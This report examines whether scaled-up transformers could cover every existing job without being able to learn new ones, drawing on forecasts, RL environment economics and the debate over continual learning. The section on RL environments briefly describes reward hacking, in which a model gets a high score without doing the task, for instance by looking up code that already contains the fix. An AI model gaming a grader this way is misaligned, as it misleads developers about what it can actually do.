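# Can scaled-up transformers do every existing job without being able to adapt to new ones?

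## What the question asks and the terms it uses

This report considers whether a machine could do every job people now hold but be unable to learn the jobs people invent later. The machine would be a larger version of today's kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system, trained on more data with no change of method. Forecasts about AI and work are usually about the broader question of when machines will be able to do everything people do for pay.

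A model might be able to do every existing job yet be unable to adapt to new ones, because only existing jobs have left records to train it on. Accountants, for example, have produced an enormous written record of standards, textbooks, tax rulings, filed accounts and long arguments about how to treat a lease. A developer can train a model on that record and pay accountants to add to it where it is thin. No such record exists for an occupation that will first appear in 2040. Nobody can name that occupation, but search-engine optimisation, the trade of getting web pages to rank high in search results, is a past example of a new one. No one worked in it in 1985, and a complete record of the world's paid work that year would have contained no web pages. People still learned the trade, by trial and from one another. It is uncertain whether a scaled-up present-day model, trained only on an equivalent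 record of today's work, could learn a new occupation in the same way.

### How developers build and run a current model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a smaller network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Each output token takes one forward pass, so a long answer takes thousands.

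The network's weights determine what the layers do to the numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its error on that token is −log p, which is about 0.7 if p is 1/2 and about 4.6 if p is 1/100. The training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Although the objective isn't defined in terms of accounts or clients, the model becomes competent at accountancy because a model without that competence predicts accountants' writing badly.

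The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, people at first mostly rewarded the answers they liked. Increasingly, developers put the model into RL environments, which are simulated tasks, such as coding problems or proofs, whose results software can check. When an attempt passes, training adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely. The article credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

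After training, the weights stop changing, and every customer gets the same ones. While it runs, a model can draw on its weights and on its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents, tool results and its own earlier output. It can get better at a task from that text alone, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three invoices coded the way a particular firm likes them may code the fourth correctly, but it loses that improvement once the three invoices are removed. An AI agent can write notes to a file and read them back next week, but the notes must fit through the context window too. People disagree about how far in-context learning and notes can stand in for continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. They also disagree about sample efficiency, or how little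 practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. This is separate from continual learning, because a system could keep learning for years and still learn very slowly.

This whole recipe is the current paradigm, and scaling it means more computing power, more data, bigger networks and more RL environments. It also allows for successor models, so a job that appears in 2030 can enter the training data of a model released in 2031. If retraining counted as adapting, any developer could meet the requirement by retraining regularly. Adaptability here therefore means the ability to become competent at a task unlike those in training without the developers retraining the model. Coverage, by contrast, is competence that comes from training on examples close to the task.

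### Tasks, jobs, occupations and the forecasts about them

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling a bank statement. An occupation is a category of people who do similar bundles of tasks. A job is one person's post with one employer, including details such as which clients pay late and what the finance director means by "urgent". Public records cover many tasks well but contain hardly anything about particular jobs. An existing job is one that people do today, so somebody could in principle collect records of it. A new job is one that appears only after a given model has finished training.

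Human-level job performance means doing the whole of a job over months, at least as well as a competent professional and at a price an employer would pay. Performing each assigned task well is not enough, because part of the job is deciding which tasks need doing and noticing when one has gone wrong.

The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey used two definitions of human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.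 Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury.

The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The gap is strange because, if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could take another seventy years to automate. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but suggest that it may be an effect of framing. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about full automation came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Wording also affected answers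 elsewhere in the survey. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

The definitions are more useful here than the dates. Neither definition fixes the list of work at a point in time, so "every task" could include tasks that nobody has invented yet. The labour definition also requires only that somebody could build a machine for each occupation. A thousand specialised systems would satisfy it, even if none could learn another's job. A respondent who expected machines to do every existing job but be unable to adapt to new ones could therefore consistently have given an early date for full automation of labour.

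AI Impacts seems not to have published a later round of its survey. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still cited the 2023 survey's figure of 2047, and warned that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

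A newer survey of a different panel uses a definition that fits the question better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard stays the same as work changes. This definition comes close to a measurable version of the first half of the question, whether transformers can do every existing job, but it excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and surgery. It also doesn't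 require the system to outperform professionals on the remaining tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so a system could meet it without doing the parts of a job that require learning, if those fall mostly in that tenth.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Both dates assume that the event happens, so the unconditional dates would be later. However, the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

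Some forecasters closer to the AI companies expect much earlier dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. This forecast covers only one occupation, though automating it might speed up the automation of others. Employees' expectations about their own work differ just as widely. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), more than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could take over at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. Dates that vary this much settle very little, and all of these later questions concern work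 that people already do.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The idea that a machine could have the first ability without the second owes its standard form to the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it turns what it starts with and what it goes through into new skill. The definition has three ingredients besides the range of tasks: priors (what the system has built in), experience (what it has practised on) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from the practice). Much simplified, a task that the system masters counts towards its intelligence in proportion to

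generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

If a system practises on nearly everything the test could contain, its skill rises but the ratio falls sharply. The experience term grows, and the difficulty term shrinks towards zero because little in the test is unfamiliar. Chollet concludes that with unlimited priors or experience, developers could produce "high skill at any number of tasks" in a system with almost no power to generalise. The machine in the question is a system of this kind whose tasks are all those in existing jobs.

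Driving is a real but partial example of AI doing an existing job without being able to adapt to new ones, since Waymo's driving system can do nothing else. The system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer, whereas Florida requires a learner to log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this. The doubt seems fair, but it doesn't affect this report's question, because having a skill is different from being able to gain one, whichever we call "intelligence".

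Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, make a similar division in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They sort definitions of AGI by whether the system can do tasks "out of the box" or can learn to do them, and by how wide a range of tasks counts. They object to the out-of-the-box definitions because nobody can test a system on everything, and the list of things to test keeps growing. Fixing the list at 2025, as the forecasting panel did, stops the growth but leaves out all new work. They also argue that people are not general learners either, because they adapt superbly within the range that evolution prepared them for and poorly outside it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagrees and says a brain can in principle learn anything computable. Whoever is right, the fair standard for a machine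 facing a new job is what a capable person could learn to do, since people will invent the job.

Something can be possible in principle but need too many resources in practice. The forum essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* compares two ways to use a network's capacity, which are storing facts and routines for each kind of task and holding a procedure for learning whatever task turns up. With unlimited resources, the two give the same behaviour. When resources are limited, the difference matters, because stored routines need capacity that grows with the variety of tasks, while a learning procedure needs a roughly constant amount. The essay compares this to sorting a list. Insertion sort, which puts items in place one at a time, works on a list of any length but takes on the order of N² steps for N items, against N log N for a better method. For a million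 items, that is about a trillion steps against twenty million. A sceptic who says insertion sort can never sort a long list is wrong each time someone uses a bigger computer to do it, but may still be right that the computation needed will one day become impossible to supply. On this picture, the first half of the question depends on whether the variety of existing work is small enough for a network of feasible size to store the routines it needs.

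### Three degrees of novelty

"New" covers very different distances from the training data. Three degrees are worth keeping apart.

An accountant does *a new instance of a familiar task* when she prepares the yearly accounts of a company she has never seen, under rules she knows. Only the figures are new, so coverage is enough almost by definition.

*A familiar task in a changed setting.* She moves to a firm with in-house software, undocumented habits and a client who sends receipts as photographs, or the tax code changes in April. She has every concept she needs, but must learn the new details and adjust, and she is more useful in her sixth month than in her first week. A model can attempt the same through in-context learning, as long as the relevant facts reach its context window and stay there.

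Some tasks *need concepts absent from training*, just as the 1985 library lacks the concepts needed to deal with search rankings. Sometimes a person who has the concept can explain it, and the newcomer only has to understand and practise, but sometimes nobody has it yet. A commenter on the complexity essay argues that people usually learn new concepts from someone else and work one out for themselves perhaps a few times in a lifetime. If that is even roughly true, most people who enter a new occupation are taught the concepts they need, and a machine that could learn from explanation and practice would match them without having to work out new concepts itself.

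New jobs do not always require a higher degree of adjustment than existing ones. A new job may consist mostly of old tasks under a new title, and then a model with good coverage could do most of it on the first day. Some existing jobs may require adjustment of the second degree every week, and research requires the third. So transformers could do every existing job without being able to adapt to new ones only if existing jobs rarely go beyond what coverage and a context window can handle and new jobs often do.

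### The three answers

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, hold that present methods can automate existing white-collar work given enough of the right data. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, objects that even existing jobs require learning on the job, which present systems cannot do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hypothesizes that broad enough training will also produce the ability to learn new things, which would let these systems do new jobs too.

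None of the three forecasts this exact combination. Douglas and Bricken offer their claim as a lower bound that would hold even if methods stopped improving, which they do not expect. The commenter on the complexity essay similarly argues that language models need only limited generality to cover an enormous share of existing tasks, and that systems built on them will quite likely reach full generality later. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 even put the two abilities in the opposite order. They thought it at least as likely as not that within ten years AI could, after twenty minutes of play, beat novices at half of all Atari games, which is a test of fast learning. They expected the automation of all occupations to come many decades after that. Atari games are a narrow test, but the answers give no sign that these researchers expected fast learning to come last.

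The LessWrong essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* comes closest to defending the view that models could do every existing job without being able to adapt to new ones. It borrows psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, the stock of things learned, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. The essay suggests that training builds crystallised intelligence much faster than fluid intelligence, so models improve mainly where somebody has supplied data. Models would then lag in fields with little data, and some existing jobs would stay out of reach. The essay gives only about a 20% chance that this pattern will seriously slow AI progress. It notes as evidence against it that abilities have been rising in many fields at once, and it expects AI-assisted research to lead before long to a new paradigm without the weakness.

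## The view that present methods can cover every existing job

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made their argument in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 podcast conversation with Patel. Both work at Anthropic, Douglas on scaling up reinforcement learning and Bricken on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

Bricken expected companies to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stopped altogether and models turned out to lack general intelligence. Bricken thought these tasks were so valuable, and data about them so easy to collect, that companies would automate them even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task" to the model. Douglas agreed that present algorithms are sufficient if developers have enough of the right data, and thought the cost of the data was trivial compared with the salaries people earn for such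 work.

This view combines a claim about learning with a claim about money. The first is that a present-day model can learn any white-collar skill for which developers have examples and a score that is nearly always right about whether an attempt worked. Douglas pointed to competitive programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer and where RL had by then brought models to the level of human experts. He conceded that there was no evidence that models learn as quickly as people. The view doesn't require them to, because a developer can make up for slow learning by buying more examples.

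Patel cited a study from Tsinghua University in which a model without RL training could answer questions as well as a version with it, given enough tries. If that held generally, RL would only make a model more reliable at what it had learned in pretraining, and more practice could not teach it what pretraining had left out. Douglas replied that the study probably used far less computing power for RL than had gone into pretraining. He added that earlier RL systems had learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level from the reward alone.

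Douglas forecast a "drop-in white collar worker", presumably a system that an employer could put directly into a person's job. He thought it very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five. Fortune (2025) quoted him as predicting a "drop in white-collar workers", which changes a forecast about machines' abilities into one about employment. His forecasts run to about May 2027 and May 2030, so neither deadline has passed.

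In one of his shorter-term forecasts, Douglas expected that by May 2026 coding agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. By then, METR had measured just over three hours for the Mythos preview, which meets the second, easier version of the forecast.

Patel also asked whether a model would reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, including going through his inbox and working out which receipts were business expenses. Douglas was sure that a model could handle company expense reports, but said the full job depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to run some RL on interpreting the tax code. He guessed that a person-month of effort would solve such problems. If he is right, what a model can do at a given date depends heavily on which tasks its developers have made time to train it on, and the five-year forecast is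 partly a forecast of a few companies' priorities.

### From recorded work to a trained model

Published text mostly contains finished work, such as filed accounts, and leaves out the steps behind it. Douglas therefore imagined pretraining on "every screen in America". The training data would then include an accountant opening the ledger, noticing that two figures don't match, searching for the missing invoice and correcting the entry. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, propose starting the same way for programming, by training on data from professionals doing the work and then using RL. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and sells them to AI labs. They think present models fall short mainly because they lack data. They compare this to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980, which would not have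 been enough with any amount of computing power.

Pretraining on such records also makes the later RL possible, because RL strengthens successful attempts and a model that always fails has none. Barber and Denain explain how this works in an article for the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and environment companies. A common kind of RL algorithm has the model attempt the same task many times and compares the scores. If 2 of 64 attempts pass, training makes the choices in those two more likely. If all 64 fail, or all pass, the scores are identical and don't show which choices were better. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and a developer might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

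Engineers then build an environment for the model to practise in. It consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing or running code, and surroundings that respond to them. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores the result. In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might have to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare its table with a reference solution. One copy of a program can support hundreds of such tasks. Mechanize simulates whole offices, with email, Slack, a code editor and a browser. Tamay Besiroglu compared the work to "creating a very boring video game", according to The Decoder.

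Most of the effort goes into the grader. At Mechanize, one engineer spends roughly a week on a task, and checking takes up more of that week than anything else. The grader usually combines ordinary software tests with a list of criteria that another language model applies. In the company's example of how grading can go wrong, a model is instructed to push its finished code to the main branch, the project's official version. The model pushes it to the main branch of its own copy, but the grader checks only the original, so the score is zero whatever the quality of the code. The opposite fault is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

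Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, though a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to SemiAnalysis. Running the model through the tasks costs money too. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

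64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480

If developers reuse the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to skimp on building a task that will use so much computing power. They have an interest in that conclusion because they sell expensive tasks, but their calculation holds if the inputs are accurate.

Developers can then lengthen the tasks. Douglas thinks long tasks are in one respect easier to score than short ones, since it is easy to tell whether a website stays up or a business makes money. However, the model must sometimes finish the task to learn from the score, and a single score after weeks of simulated work gives little information about which of thousands of steps went wrong. Bricken answered that models, like people, could practise the hard parts separately.

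Models would need a very large amount of practice. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, calculate that the maths problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, would take a person about six years of continuous work. They estimate that for RL to use as much computing power as pretraining, developers would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years. They propose making many of these tasks from existing software. In "replication training", the model receives a detailed specification of a program and must write one that behaves identically, so the original program provides the correct outputs. They doubt that this alone would automate all labour, because a model could become an excellent programmer without becoming competent at management or at planning outside software.

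A developer pays once to train a skill into a model, and every deployed copy then has it. People have to be trained individually, so the thousandth accountant costs about as much to train as the first. Erdil and colleagues also predict that rich enough environments will produce models that can learn from their successes and failures in real workplaces. Such models would be adaptable, but Douglas and Bricken's argument does not depend on this.

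### What coverage costs for a large and a small occupation

*Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which lists Douglas and Patel among the company's investors, puts total pay at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Almost any data budget looks small next to these sums. But a method that covers every existing job also has to cover occupations with very few workers.

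Figures for May 2025 in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) allow a rough comparison of accountants with geographers. If covering an occupation takes 100,000 tasks, which is a guess, the prices above give a total of $470 million: $2,000 to build each task, $2,400 to train on it, and $30 million for faithful copies of 100 programs. The comparison also assumes that the developer takes over the entire occupation at a fifth of present wages, and it ignores the cost of running the model.

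| | Accountants and auditors | Geographers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,449,500 | 1,400 |
| Mean yearly wage | $94,750 | $102,350 |
| Yearly wage bill | $137 billion | $143 million |
| Yearly revenue at a fifth of wages | $27 billion | $29 million |
| Time to recover $470 million | 6 days | 16 years |

The guess hardly matters for accountants, because the developer would still recover the cost in about two months if coverage took ten times as much data. For geographers, the outcome depends on the guess. The developer would break even in under three years with a tenth as many tasks, but it would take sixteen years with the full number, and by then much of the data would describe an outdated job.

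The number of experts could be a limit, as well as the amount of money. At Mechanize's rate of a week per task, writing 100,000 tasks takes about 2,000 working years. One in 700 accountants could do that much work in a year, but it would take all the country's geographers more than a year.

These figures probably understate the return on covering small occupations. Geographers share much of their work with surveyors and data analysts, so a developer that had already covered those occupations would need fewer new tasks for geographers. The official count also leaves out self-employed people and workers in other countries. Spending $470 million on each of the roughly 830 occupations in the survey would cost $390 billion, which is less than 4% of one year's US wages by the same count. On these assumptions, a developer determined to cover every occupation could afford to, but a company that chose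 occupations by their return would leave out many small ones until data became cheaper.

The cost is much harder to justify for a single position. At $4,400 a task, about 21 tasks cost as much as the average accountant earns in a year. Nobody will pay that to build environments around one firm's late-paying clients and undocumented habits, so a model would have to learn these from its context window. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objects that most jobs depend so much on skills of this kind that no set of skills trained in advance could automate even one such job.

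### Work that is hard to record or score

A screen recording may show that an accountant queried one invoice and passed another, but not that the supplier's manner on the phone made her suspicious. A lot of professional knowledge is recorded no better than this. RL can still find a way to do a task that nobody has written down, as the Go programs did, provided that a grader can score the result. Engineers can also build some unwritten rules into the grader, though somebody has to notice each rule first. Mechanize, for example, designs tasks that a model fails if it ignores a project's coding conventions or settles a question it should have put to a colleague. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a serious obstacle mainly where the result is also hard to score.

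Results are hard to score when they take years to appear. RL of the kind described above needs dozens of attempts from the same starting point, which are easy to run in a simulated spreadsheet. A bank that lends to a new company learns only once, and years later, whether the loan was a good idea. Its old files are an imperfect substitute because they contain outcomes only for the loans it made, not for those it refused. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in programming. A test suite can check whether code works today, but it can't easily check whether the code will be maintainable or whether an early design decision will be impossible to reverse. Douglas accepts that progress in biology will depend partly on how fast cells grow, but he expects developers to run enough trials in parallel in many other fields.

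Developers can partly avoid this problem by having experts score a model's decisions when it makes them. The model then learns to make decisions that experts approve of, which may differ from good ones. This is a serious limit if the goal is superhuman judgement, but a smaller one here, because the model only has to match human professionals. They also learn much of their trade from the approval of senior colleagues, long before they see how their decisions turn out.

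The size of an occupation matters again for rare events. If a kind of emergency comes up once in 1,000 working years, American accountants meet it about 1,450 times a year between them, and American geographers once or twice. Even perfect records would contain almost no examples from the smaller occupation. Simulation can add examples, as it does for Waymo's cars, but mostly for emergencies that somebody thought to simulate. One kind of emergency this rare would hardly matter to an employer, but if a job had 500 such kinds, a worker would meet one every two years on average, and a system that handled all of them badly would not be doing the whole job.

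The five-year forecast does not cover physical work, which is a large part of existing work. The largest occupation in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey is home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million employees. Bricken brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people, such as opening a door, are hard for machines, while tasks hard for people, such as adding large numbers, are easy for machines. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement for far longer than reasoning.

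Douglas thinks the paradox is "a little bit fake" and blames missing data for the slower progress in robotics. Programming has the internet and GitHub, a vast public store of code, but there is no comparable store of human movement. He argued that robotics would be advancing about as fast as programming if developers had motion recordings of a reasonable share of the population in daily life.

Patel disagrees and calls robotics an algorithms problem. People can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, so Patel argues that the hardware must be good enough and that robots lack a human-like ability to learn. This is good evidence about the hardware but weaker evidence about data, since the operators have had decades of practice handling objects. Both views could be right, because a better algorithm would need less data and enough data might make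 up for a worse algorithm.

Even if Douglas is right, data on physical work will cost more to collect than screen recordings, because somebody has to put sensors on workers or send robots into homes. A robot also cannot make 64 attempts at lifting the same patient. Douglas expected a gap of about a decade in which machines do the white-collar work and people's main advantage is that they make "fantastic robots". His argument therefore supports a much earlier date for office jobs than for all jobs.

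### Jobs that do not exist yet

The method relies on people who already do the work. They make the recordings, know what a grader should check, and use the software that engineers copy. Their wages also make the data worth buying. An occupation that first appears after a model's training has none of this, except where it consists of old tasks under a new title. Suppose search-engine optimisation had begun with 100 people earning today's average US wage of $69,770. Their combined pay, about $7 million a year, would have bought fewer than 1,600 tasks at the price assumed above. The return on collecting data rises as an occupation grows, so under this method people would do a new job first, and models would take it over once developers had collected the data and retrained them.

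Douglas and Bricken could therefore be right about every existing white-collar job without settling whether the resulting system could learn a new one. In the same conversation, Bricken said that larger models learn from fewer examples and that present models were probably still smaller than a human brain. Douglas expected models to start learning on the job within a year or two. Both were predicting that models will become better learners, but the argument from data was meant to hold even if they never do.

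## The view that existing jobs already require learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay, a month after that conversation, Patel (2025) rejected Bricken's forecast. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped, and he thought more training data would change little. In his view, models would do many separate tasks tolerably well but could not work as employees, because they do not get better at a job by doing it.

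### What a video editor learns in six months

Patel's view comes from trying to use language models in his own business. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building tools to tidy up interview transcripts, choose clips to post online and help draft essays. These are short, text-in, text-out tasks that ought to suit a language model, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. His bigger concern was that he had no way to raise that rating. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked and by thinking about how to work better, without anyone having to build an RL environment for each part of their work.

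A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel compares people who use language models to a teacher whose pupils get only one attempt each, since every session starts from the same weights. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil, who has never played, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no notes would ever be good enough.

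Patel's test for on-the-job learning is whether an AI video editor, after six months, would understand his preferences, the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. In 2025 he put even odds on an AI passing by 2032. When he asked Amodei the same question in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei guessed, also at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three years. Amodei expected the system to operate a computer, look through earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what viewers had written, and ask Patel and his staff questions.

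Models already do some of this learning within a session. When Patel drafts an essay with one, the first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result, the next suggestion can be good. The model loses that understanding of his style when the session ends. Programming tools compress long sessions into summaries to try to preserve what the model has learned. Patel found that after this step Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement that had taken effort, because the summary left out the reason for it.

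The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), thinks much of this is a failure to use the models well. If a few paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could collect good examples and supply them at the start of every session. A programmer could explain an improvement in a code comment, which the model would read in the next session. An employer could also fine-tune a model from time to time, training it a little further on the firm's own work. Unlike the saxophone teacher, someone teaching a model can start with the same pupil in the same state as often as necessary, and give it hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes. Mowshowitz adds that a hundred hours is very little compared with what it takes to train people. American doctors need a college degree, medical school and a residency, and in many jobs a new employee costs more than they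 bring in for years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's essay that fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most work. In 2025, models were failing at programming tasks that take a person three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to make much difference. Greenblatt attributed these failures mostly to models being poor agents or getting confused. Models have since managed many software tasks of that length, so this explanation accounts for fewer of their remaining failures.

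These replies make it likely that a determined employer could have got more out of the models of 2025 than Patel did, but they are weaker evidence that a model could do a whole job. Most of Mowshowitz's remedies need somebody to notice what the model should remember and then write it down or find examples of it, which is part of the editor's job. He also suggests that a specialised model could pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as employees do, but somebody would still have to handle those cases.

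In August 2026 Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, still held that models can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only leave themselves notes between sessions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. By contrast, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, with no special breakthrough.

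### Whether a written record can replace experience

Programming looks like a counterexample to Patel's view. Amodei told Patel that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code, and that people seldom complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the codebase, the full text of a company's programs, acts as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as a concession. He said an engineer may need six months to get to know a codebase, but the model reads it into its context window and has what it needs. Patel said he didn't know what to make of this, and turned to whether AI tools were making programmers more productive at all.

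Amodei's example is good evidence that a model can become familiar with a job without changing its weights, if the knowledge is written down. Codebases are unusually complete records because a program does what its text specifies. The history of a video editor's work shows what she cut but seldom why, and she needs the reasons to edit a different interview. Code can lack the reasons too, as Patel found when Claude Code undid his improvement. Employers could capture some of the missing reasons by recording meetings and asking staff to explain their decisions, but they would first have to know which decisions need explaining.

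Even a complete record has to fit into the context window. Amodei compares a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading, and says that making windows longer is only an engineering problem. This seems plausible for text. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, comes to 2 million words, which is under 3 million tokens. Video needs far more tokens. Patel puts an hour of it at around a million in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), so 1,000 hours would need around a billion.

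A transformer has to store intermediate results for every token in its context. In Llama 3 70B, an older model that Patel uses as an example, these take up 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, six months of text would need nearly a terabyte of memory, and the video would need 320 terabytes. Researchers can compress this store in several ways, and an editor hardly needs to remember every frame, but choosing what to keep is a large part of learning a job. Patel points out that people keep the useful lessons from their work and forget most of the rest, rather than carrying around a growing transcript. He concludes that models will have to do something similar by changing their weights.

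Changing the weights takes many more examples than learning from context does. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, updates its autocomplete model from what users do. But it has over 400 million requests a day to learn from, and it uses all of them to learn one thing: which suggested edits people accept. An editor working at one company produces far less data. Patel treats continual learning and sample efficiency as closely connected problems because a job supplies only a little experience, and a model must be able to learn a lot from it.

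### How much data people and models need

A more fundamental objection comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Patel paraphrased it in his interview with Amodei, though he wasn't sure Sutton would put it that way. On this argument, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Current models do need them, which suggests that developers are scaling the wrong thing. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, reasons similarly. He compares hiring experts to write training examples with building earlier expert systems, when companies paid experts to help program their knowledge directly, and he suspects that models still lack "the critical core of learning".

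Sutton gives his own view in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. He says that all learning is continual and that the phrase "continual learning" would once have seemed redundant. He thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction. If so, no set of environments could completely cover even today's work. How much that matters depends on the job, since a fixed approximation might be good enough to reconcile bank statements for years.

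Patel compares how much data people and models learn from. At 2,000 words an hour, a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much, which is the ratio Patel quotes. Counting everything people see, hear and feel would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and lower the ratio to hundreds or thousands. Patel doubts that this extra input explains human intelligence, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But people who lack one sense still take in a great deal through the others, so his argument shows only that no single sense is essential.

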